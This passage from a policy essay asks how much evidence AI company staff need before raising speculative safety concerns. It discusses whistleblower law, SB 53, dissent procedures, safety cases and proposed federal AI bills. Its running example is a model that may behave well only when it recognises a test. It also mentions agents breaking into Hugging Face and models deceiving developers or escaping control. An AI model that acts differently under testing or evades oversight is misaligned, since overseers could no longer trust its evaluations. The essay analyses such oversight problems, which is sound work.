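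Selection could also work in the other direction. People who expect AI to go well may be more likely to join a company that builds it, and their shares give them a reason to go on expecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because governments would use high estimates to justify limiting people's freedom, and they think those who want the limits should have to justify the estimates. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

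The reader has a point about the confidence of that claim. The argument about who owes whom a justification still holds, but it depends on coercion, and the researcher at the launch meeting isn't asking to limit anyone's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy and allow that companies may find them helpful. They also accept someone describing a mechanism and admitting that she has no number. A colleague who insists on a number may lead her to make one up, which is the practice they criticize.

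### Speculative risks and present harms

Some critics think that talk of speculative risks draws attention away from harms that are already happening. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* makes this argument and recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, likewise write that AI safety has prioritized speculative risks over more immediate ones that affect people unequally. In their survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 5 percent named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to work on risks that already concern the public, such as disinformation, which researchers and the British public both ranked among their top three.

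The survey is a limited guide to which concerns deserve a hearing. Only 7.6 percent of the people invited took part, and they answered in the summer of 2024, two years before agents broke into Hugging Face.

Neither work measures whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. With a fixed budget, it would. If two colleagues spend a week on whether a model recognises tests, they can't spend that week on whether it gives worse advice to people who write poor English. This argument is much weaker against a remark that takes three minutes.

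A high bar for evidence can also exclude concerns about present harms. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there had been no massive evidence of it. They point out that some discrimination is much easier to find than the rest. Developers can readily spot a language model's openly hostile statements about a group and train it not to make them, but the model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru also concerned such harms, and the company likewise objected to the quality of the evidence. People who want more attention for present harms therefore have good reason to oppose large budgets for speculative ones, but less reason to support a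 high bar for raising a concern.

### How a demand for evidence can prevent evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits for strong evidence before acting may make that evidence harder to get. They think the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because technology companies choose what to disclose and employ or fund many of the people who study AI. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of the decisions that led to them, so outside researchers could not learn from those decisions.

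Their best example for speculative risks comes from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who wrote that scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer and a warming climate before anyone had detected either. The predictions led people to look. A scientist who had followed the data rule would have kept the prediction to herself, and others would have had less reason to take the measurements. But scientists who suspected ozone damage knew what they needed to measure. The researcher at the launch meeting doesn't, so raising her concern may produce nothing for a long time.

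Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in it and wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison fits speculative risks less well because the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco case shows that people can demand proof in bad faith, but not whether a particular project head is doing so.

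The same caution applies to their complaint about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued that highly committal policies should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not list, and the article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers had a right to know about these affiliations, but pointing them out doesn't answer the article's argument.

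Their point about documents is more relevant to employees. Lawyers commonly warn companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent in court could use an engineer's email about a design fault to show that the company knew about it. An engineer's manager may tell her that a concern needs written evidence, while the legal department tells her not to write it down. If she follows both pieces of advice, she can't raise the concern.

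Casper and colleagues would require less evidence for process regulation than for substantive regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register a model or report an incident. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce information and a mistaken one would mainly create some unnecessary paperwork. The paperwork could add up, since they list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by independent outsiders. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome ones.

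A company could divide its own decisions in a similar way. Writing down the researcher's concern and asking two people to examine the transcripts would be process measures, while holding the launch would be a substantive one. But the argument for process assumes that there is something to find. If a concern is about a model that nobody has built, the company could document its present models perfectly and still learn little about the concern.

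### The evidence dilemma

Whoever bears the burden of proof about an advanced AI system is likely to lose the argument. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The launch goes ahead if the researcher has to show that the model is dangerous, but never happens if the head of the project has to show that it is safe to the standard expected of an aircraft.

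In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. More than 100 experts guided the report, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, so people who favour acting early and people who favour waiting can both cite it.

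One cause of the delay is the gap between tests and real use. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. Competition is another cause, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

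In 2025, several AI companies' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. This was a middle course between waiting for proof of danger before taking precautions and withholding the models until they were proven safe.

The dilemma is hardest for decisions that are expensive and difficult to undo, which is why Bengio and colleagues worry about entrenching bad measures. Raising a concern or reviewing it for a week doesn't entrench anything. Even the launch in the example could wait a few days without much harm, although competition might make the delay more harmful.

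People also differ over what counts as evidence. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count as evidence observed harms, predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They recommend protecting whistleblowers and adopting policies that generate evidence, which Casper and colleagues also want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a call for governments to set up reporting by frontier developers that produces evidence.

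The researcher's mechanism and handful of transcripts count as evidence under the Californian definition, though weak evidence. A colleague who tells her she has none is using a narrower definition than the governor's advisers did.

### Going outside the company

Ethicists have argued for decades about the evidence needed for whistleblowing, which here means taking a concern outside the organisation. The best-known account is by the philosopher Richard De George, whom Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* credits with five criteria. An employee may go public if the company threatens serious harm to the public, she has told her immediate superior about it, and she has then tried the other internal channels without success. According to LLRX, a website for legal researchers, she has a duty to do so if she also has accessible, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable and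 impartial observer, and good reason to believe that going public will prevent the harm.

A strict condition makes sense for going public, because an employee who does so may ruin colleagues who did nothing wrong, and she can't take the accusation back. Her managers will probably deny it, so without documents she may also suffer for nothing, and it would be harsh to say she has a duty to go public without them.

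But De George requires documents only before an employee is obligated to go public. Without them, she may still go public if she has met his first three conditions. The second is to tell her superior, and he requires no proof for that. Anyone who uses his theory to defend the data rule is applying his strictest condition to internal reports, where he asks for the least.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) tested this kind of theory, which he calls the standard theory, against Roger Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission. The theory justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. When Boisjoly testified, Challenger's crew were already dead. He could still prevent a false official record, but Davis thought that calling a false record a harm stretches the word to mean little more than a moral wrong. Davis argued that the theory is flawed if it can't account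 for one of the most admired whistleblowers.

The condition about evidence causes a problem at an earlier moment, the evening before the launch. Boisjoly could not put a number on his concern, and he did not convince the managers who heard him out. Whether he would have convinced an impartial observer is hard to say now that everyone knows what happened. If not, De George's theory would not have obliged him to call a newspaper that night, although he was right and seven lives depended on it. The theory would still have left him free to argue his case to his superiors without proof, as he had already done. The more serious difficulty was time, since he had only a few hours to try every other channel before going public.

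Davis proposed that the duty to speak comes from complicity. On this view, employees must reveal what they know when their own work would otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing by their organisation. Their belief that it would must be justified and true, but they don't need documents that would persuade a stranger. This theory requires less evidence than the other, but it also requires serious wrongdoing. The head of the project in the launch meeting is doing nothing seriously wrong if he honestly believes that the tests were adequate. On either theory, the researcher probably has no duty to go to the press.

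Boisjoly's standard was lower than De George's. In *Closing Remarks*, he told engineers not to "sit passively in meetings" when they knew in their hearts that they had something constructive to contribute. Heartfelt conviction is a poor test of whether a warning is true, and engineers who were just as sure but turned out to be mistaken are rarely heard from. Conviction is much easier to defend as a test of whether to speak up in a meeting.

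### What a review is worth

A simple calculation can help with the middle bar, for investigation. Let *p* be the chance that a concern is real, *r* the chance that raising it averts the loss if it is, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost of reviewing the concern. Raising it is worthwhile for the company if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the researcher is right about the model. If she is, the company stands to lose $50 million in refunds, repairs and lost customers. A review has a 10 percent chance of preventing the loss, perhaps because it would find the problem half the time and managers would act on a fifth of those findings. The expected benefit of a review is 0.01 × 0.1 × $50 million = $50,000. If the review costs $20,000, the company should want her to speak, even though she is 99 percent likely to be wrong.

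With the other figures unchanged, the review breaks even when *p* is $20,000 / (0.1 × $50 million), or 0.4 percent. The company needs to know whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, since at the lower figure the review would be worth $500, but it doesn't need to distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent. The participants in the extinction tournament disagreed by at least a factor of 100, and the calculation can't justify raising a concern when reasonable people differ by that much.

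The high-bar side has another good objection. If the loss were $50 billion, the review would break even at a probability of 0.0004 percent, so almost any disaster story would qualify. Anyone could get a worry past the bar by making the disaster bigger. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. One defence is to use the calculation only to choose between cheap steps, and to rank concerns by their return. The researcher's review returns $2.50 for each dollar spent. If the safety team already has enough concerns whose reviews return $4, hers should wait, however large her estimate of the loss.

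False alarms also lower *r*. If mistaken warnings have made managers only a third as likely to act on a finding, the same review is worth about $17,000 and no longer pays for itself. Each person who raises a weak concern therefore slightly reduces the value of the next person's concern, and the formula leaves this out unless someone adds it to *c*.

The formula also leaves out the researcher's own interests. The company gains $30,000 on average if she speaks, but her warning will probably be mistaken, and a mistaken warning may damage her reputation. She can calculate correctly that the company ought to hear from her and still have a good reason of her own to say nothing.

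### Five weak signals

The calculation treats one person's concern in isolation, but several people in a company may each have noticed something, and together they may know much more than any one of them.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model behaves well only in tests. Five people each look at different transcripts, and each finds something odd. If the problem exists, a person has a 30 percent chance of finding something odd, and if it doesn't, a 10 percent chance. Each finding is therefore three times as likely if the problem is real, and statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent finding multiplies them by 3, so after *n* findings the probability is

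3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 99).

| Independent findings | Probability that the problem is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

The concern has about a 3 percent chance of being right given one finding and a 71 percent chance given all five, even though nobody has run a new test. That difference could change the launch decision. Suppose that holding the launch would cost $10 million and give the company an even chance of averting the $50 million loss. The delay would be worth about $0.7 million at 3 percent, far less than it costs, but nearly $18 million at 71 percent.

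The data rule prevents the five from pooling their evidence. Each knows only about her own transcripts, puts the chance at about 3 percent, and correctly concludes that she lacks solid data. If all five follow the rule, nobody speaks and everyone stays at 3 percent, even though none of them has reasoned badly about her own evidence. If the rule allowed people to mention a 3 percent worry, the first remark might prompt someone else to speak.

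The head of the project may end up more confident that nothing is wrong than he was before he asked. If he assumes that anyone who had seen something odd would have said so, he will take each silence to mean the person found nothing. A person finds nothing 70 percent of the time if the problem is real and 90 percent of the time if it isn't, so each silence multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.7/0.9. After five silences he puts the probability at about 0.3 percent, which is below the 0.4 percent at which a review would be worthwhile. He would have sensible reasons to turn down the review, even though the probability is 71 percent given everything the people in the room have seen.

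The probability is lower if the five people share a source. If they all read the same odd transcript, or all heard about it from the same colleague, they have one finding between them and the probability is 3 percent. If three of them share a source and the other two each have their own, there are three findings and the probability is 21 percent. Anyone who counts one finding as five will put the probability at 71 percent instead of 3 percent. Defenders of a high bar fear this kind of groupthink, and it may apply to the public warnings of September 2026, when several AI staff spoke up within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and may have been repeating much the same evidence.

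Pooling also misleads people if they count only the reports of a problem. Suppose 100 people had looked at separate transcripts. About 10 would find something odd even if the model were fine, and about 30 if it weren't. Five reports would be strong evidence that the model is fine. Someone who knows only that five colleagues are worried can't tell this case from the one in the table.

The data rule probably makes both mistakes more likely. People who can't raise a half-formed worry in a meeting may still mention it to one another at lunch, which Morrison and Milliken thought plausible. Each hears the worry from two or three friends and takes that as confirmation, although the worry may have started with a single transcript. Colleagues who found nothing odd have no reason to say so. By the time someone tells the head of the project, the group may be more certain than its evidence justifies,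 and he may be right to discount some of what he hears.

The researcher could reduce this problem without measuring anything. She could tell the meeting which transcripts bothered her, whether she found them herself, and how many ordinary ones she had read. A second person could then check whether his own worry came from the same transcripts, and a third, who had read 200 transcripts and found nothing wrong, could say so.

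## What rules and practices let people raise a concern without proof?

Formal rules seldom require employees to prove a danger before reporting it. Whistleblower laws generally require a reasonable belief, and some company policies require less. But most of these laws cover a narrow range of dangers, and none can stop colleagues from asking an employee how she knows. When nobody can test a concern, rules that require the developer to show that a model is safe help more. Unwritten rules are harder to change, and there is little evidence on how to change them.

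### Belief instead of proof

The wording of a formal rule settles how sure the speaker has to be and what the concern has to be about.

| Rule | What the speaker needs | What the concern must be about |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Reasonable cause to believe" | A breach of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| EU whistleblower directive, as the AI Act applies it | Reasonable grounds to believe, which can include a reasonable suspicion | A breach of the law that has happened or is very likely |
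| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Reasonable belief | An AI security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
| NASA's formal dissent | A sound rationale | A decision important enough for senior managers to review |
| US nuclear regulator's differing professional opinions | A written professional judgement | An established position of the agency |

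None of these rules requires measurements. The difficulty for a speculative risk is mostly in the right-hand column.

California passed SB 53 in 2025 to regulate companies that train the largest AI models. According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, the law forbids these companies from punishing certain employees who report information about a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

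Legal protection for reporting a danger, rather than a crime, is new. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Sayidali and colleagues point out that such laws did not help the AI staff who signed the 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Most speculative AI risks are not yet illegal either.

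SB 53 still defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* describes it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing something on a short list, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

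The researcher might well have reasonable cause to believe that her model recognises tests, but she would have more trouble with the word "specific". She can explain how the habit arose, but not what the model would do with it or to whom, and a model that is only lazier with customers than with testers would not kill anyone. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* comes closer to her worry in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception has to happen outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrate that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and she can't show much of this.

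Her job matters too, because SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. An engineer who found the same odd transcripts while building a billing tool would probably have to rely on the general statute, and so would need to suspect a breach of the law.

An earlier draft of SB 53, which LegiPlex summarises, protected employees who reported that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk" or that it had made misleading statements about managing such risk. The final wording also requires the danger to be specific and substantial. A draft Trump administration executive order of November 2025, published in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, still called SB 53 "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. That objection has some force against the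 duties SB 53 places on companies, which cost money whether or not the danger is real. It has less force against the whistleblower clause, because when a worry is mistaken, the company only has to refrain from punishing the person who raised it.

The EU's rules require less evidence but place tighter limits on what a report can be about. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. According to its preamble, the directive protects people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence, but not people who pass on unsubstantiated rumours. The concern must still be about a breach. The researcher could perhaps argue that her company had broken its duty to assess systemic risks, which the AI Act imposes on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. She would then be reporting a gap in the company's assessment, which she could do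 without knowing what risks, if any, the company had missed.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current staff, former employees and contractors. A company would commit a violation under the bill if it failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If courts read that literally, the first person to mention a danger would have a weaker claim than the second, because the company would not yet have failed to respond. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

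### Company policies and dissent procedures

Company policies tend to have looser wording. Google's code of conduct has for years ended by telling staff to speak up "if you see something that you think isn't right", which requires only a belief that something is wrong. Timnit Gebru's dispute with the company suggests that such wording does little to determine what happens after someone speaks up.

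The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, gave any employee the right to raise concerns about possible violations or about how the company was implementing the framework. The researcher could use the right to raise concerns about implementation to report that the company was relying on tests the model may recognise, without claiming that the model is dangerous. In its 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible non-compliance. That is narrower, because a company can fully comply with its own policy and still release a model that recognises tests. xAI's 2025 risk framework mentioned protection for employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but few speculative risks are imminent, or at least few people could show that they are.

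California's SB 53 now sets minimum requirements for the companies it covers, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The companies must have a reasonable process for anonymous internal reports, update the person who made the report each month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

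NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have procedures that let people disagree with a decision without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. At NASA, someone who takes part in a decision can agree, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and the reasons for their positions, and a more senior manager decides. The dissenter needs a sound rationale, not just stubborn opposition. This procedure would have given the engineer who left his email unsent during the Columbia mission a legitimate way to take his concern past his managers.

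At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a differing professional opinion. The filing describes the agency's position, the employee's view, and what could happen if the agency does not change its mind. A panel then reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest one of its members. Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one in 2013. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand shaking from nearby earthquake faults. The panel disagreed with him, and so did the senior official who heard his appeal in 2014.

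Peck lost, but he obtained a written answer to an argument about an earthquake that had not happened. A dissent procedure can guarantee little more than that. It also requires a decision to dissent from and a person who can state her view well enough to put it beside the official one. It therefore suits an engineer who has already lost an argument better than the researcher at the launch meeting, who has not yet started one.

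### When the company has to supply the evidence

A company can decide in advance that missing evidence counts against going ahead. Axios reports that in August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the work would presumably have continued as planned. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, so the precaution came before the evidence that justified it. One case can't show how often such a precaution turns out to be unnecessary.

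The difference between the two rules is easy to see with numbers. Suppose that a company runs *n* independent tests, none of which shows the dangerous behaviour. It can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate of that behaviour *q* for which

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

After 100 clean tests, the company can rule out only misbehavior rates above about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean tests. If someone has to prove danger, 100 clean tests are a reason to launch. But if the company has to rule out a rate of one in a thousand, it has a reason to keep testing, and an engineer doesn't need an example of the model misbehaving to object that 100 tests are too few.

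The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is what the researcher doubts. If she is right, 3,000 clean tests are no better than 100 at ruling out the problem. A company that applied the rule strictly to her concern could never launch, so it would need some other reason for confidence, such as limits on what the model can access. This is the strongest practical argument against extending "cannot rule out" thresholds to every worry. OpenAI applies them to a few capabilities it defined beforehand.

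The company also sets the threshold and can change it, as OpenAI was doing in August. Anthropic took a different position that month, holding that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that the length and robustness of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Neither company's approach gave outsiders much say in whether the evidence was good enough.

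Requiring a safety case is a more thorough way to make a developer supply the evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments that an AI developer could make. The first three are that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, and that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth, for later systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

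Suppose the head of the project had written a safety case based on the model's trustworthiness. One step would be that the model behaved well in tests, and the next that its behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour with customers. The researcher can question the second step without showing that the model is dangerous. Her few transcripts are weak proof of danger, but they are quite a good reason to doubt that the tests are a good guide. The head would then have to repair the argument or choose another, for example by showing that the model could do little harm in this product even if it misbehaved.

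Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A product team that has already fixed its launch date could easily treat a safety case the same way.

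A standard is necessary too, because no developer can show that a model is perfectly safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set one. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a very large developer would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess its precautions, which would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is less demanding than the numerical reliability standards for aircraft, and would leave assessors plenty of room for judgement.

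### When the government has to prove the danger

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would put the burden on the government. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

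Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which has similar thresholds but a different procedure. The table draws on the summary from Trahan's office, Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), and an account by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
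| What the government must establish | An imminent catastrophic risk, in a written finding; a preliminary determination is enough for a provisional order | An imminent risk, how and when the harm could happen, and that nothing less restrictive would work |
| Who reviews the decision | An administrative hearing, if the developer asks for one, and then the courts | The court decides every question itself, without deference to the department or to independent evaluators |
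| How long the order lasts | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | 45 days, after which the government must prove its case again |

Both bills would require the government to justify stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model first and then bear the burden of proof at a hearing, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge before the model could be stopped.

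Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Wiblin thinks it unclear whether this covers a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction in the next year. It would plainly cover a near-certain accident that would kill 51 people, though the extinction risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The FRONTIER Act, whose text the Office of Rep. Trahan published, has the same problem because it defines an imminent risk in the same words.

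There is a serious case for requiring strong evidence before a government can stop an AI model, because it could otherwise use a suspicion as a pretext. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz condemns the bill, quotes Bullock's explanation that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. Anthropic has reason to worry about that. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

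Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made a similar argument in his reply, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should apply a meaningful standard, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never ...". He compared the procedure to emergency orders against workplace and chemical hazards. He said the thresholds came from California law and was open to changing them. His firmest promise was that Anthropic would rewrite a different part of the bill, which would override some state laws.

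Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also argued that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered anything under thresholds of $1 billion or 50 deaths, but those thresholds apply to the risk, not the damage done. An attack that did little harm could therefore qualify if it revealed an imminent danger of much more. However, the government would have had to explain how and when that greater harm would occur, and a week after the attack OpenAI itself was still working out what its agents had done.

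Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act both set a lower bar for reporting than for stopping a model. Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and Cimino says it would require developers to report a model that breaks containment and reaches outside systems. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under the FRONTIER Act require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A speculative risk could therefore be reported before there was enough evidence to justify an order to stop the model.

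Neither bill had passed by the end of November. On 19 November, Trahan's office released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress, so the terms may change again in 2027.

### What a formal channel leaves alone

The researcher may say nothing at the launch meeting even if her company has a hotline, a non-retaliation policy and a dissent procedure, and honours all of them. She expects to be asked for a number and to look foolish, not to be fired, and no statute protects people from looking foolish.

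A formal channel can even make people want more evidence before they speak up. Under SB 53, the company has to keep telling the person what its investigation has found, and the directors will see the report within three months. These rules help someone who fears a cover-up, but they also mean that mentioning a half-formed worry starts an inquiry into colleagues' work. Faced with that prospect, hospital staff held their remarks to the standard of an accusation, and AI staff may do the same.

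Anonymity also has drawbacks. In a 2016 article for Harvard Business Review, James Detert and Ethan Burris argued that anonymous channels can imply that it is unsafe to speak openly. Anonymity also makes it harder for the people best able to test the researcher's worry to ask her which transcripts she had read and how many looked normal.

Detert has since written about "deep rules," unwritten understandings about what nobody can say even where people feel safe on the surface. His examples in *What You Still Can't Say at Work* (Detert, 2025) include telling a boss that employees don't trust key leaders, or that the company is already growing enough. The second is close to what some AI staff have wanted to tell their executives. A company can invite criticism of its tests and meetings while employees still feel unable to say that it should slow down.

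Staff also learn from what happens to other people. Wiblin says OpenAI fired three safety researchers in separate meetings held at the same time. The company later cited a breach of trust that it would not specify, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the firings grew out of an investigation into leaks. If so, they may have had nothing to do with raising concerns internally. But colleagues who didn't know the reason could easily have concluded that raising concerns might get them fired, whatever the company's written policy.

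### Leaders who contradict the rule

If people stay quiet because they expect a bad reaction, a leader who reacts well should change their minds, at least about that leader. *How Leaders Inspire Voice* tested this in an experiment. Before the teams met, Brykman and Maerz measured how strongly each member held implicit voice theories and averaged the scores for each team. The teams then did several tasks under a leader who was secretly working for the researchers and who accepted members' suggestions in some teams and rejected them in others.

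Teams whose leader had accepted suggestions saw the climate for speaking up as better and said they were more willing to speak. The link between climate and willingness was strongest in teams that held implicit voice theories most strongly. Brykman and Maerz had predicted this, reasoning that a welcoming climate is more noticeable to people who expect the opposite and contradicts what they believe.

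The model can be written in simplified form. Let *A* be 1 if the leader accepted suggestions and 0 if not, *T* the team's average belief, *K* the climate and *V* the willingness to speak:

*K* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*A* + *a*₂*T* + *a*₃*AT*

*V* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*K* + *b*₂*T* + *b*₃*KT*

The leader's effect through the climate is then (*a*₁ + *a*₃*T*)(*b*₁ + *b*₃*T*). In a follow-up analysis, *b*₃ was 1.58 (95 percent interval 0.13 to 3.05), so a better climate made more difference to teams with stronger beliefs. However, *a*₃ was −0.74 (−1.55 to 0.08). That estimate could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, the leader's behaviour did less to improve the climate in those teams, which works against the first effect. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to the claim that people with strong beliefs respond to a good climate than to the claim that a welcoming leader helps them most.

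The experiment also measured what people said they would do, because its design gave no later chance to observe what they did. The teams were new and short-lived, so the experiment can't show whether years under such a leader would change the beliefs. A leader who welcomes suggestions for a task may also be less welcoming to an unproved warning about a launch.

By the same logic, Detert and Burris recommended in 2016 that managers ask people for their views instead of relying on an open-door policy, do it often enough that it becomes ordinary, play down signs of rank, and tell people afterwards what happened to their ideas. The evidence for these practices as a package is mostly correlational. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* describes a study of employees at hundreds of organisations that identified 35 kinds of behaviour people often see as courageous, such as challenging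 a boss about strategy. The more courage people thought a behaviour took, the less often it happened. Teams and organisations where people saw more of these behaviours did better, although successful organisations may also be easier places to be brave.

At the launch meeting, the head of the project could ask "Has anyone seen something they can't explain?" instead of "Does anyone see a reason to wait?", which invites only people with a case for delay. The researcher could then speak up without having an explanation. He could answer the question first himself, with a doubt he can't support. If she then mentions the transcripts, he could ask what it would take to check them before he asks how sure she is. Nobody seems to have tested these wordings, but they take almost no effort to try.

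### Scripted phrases

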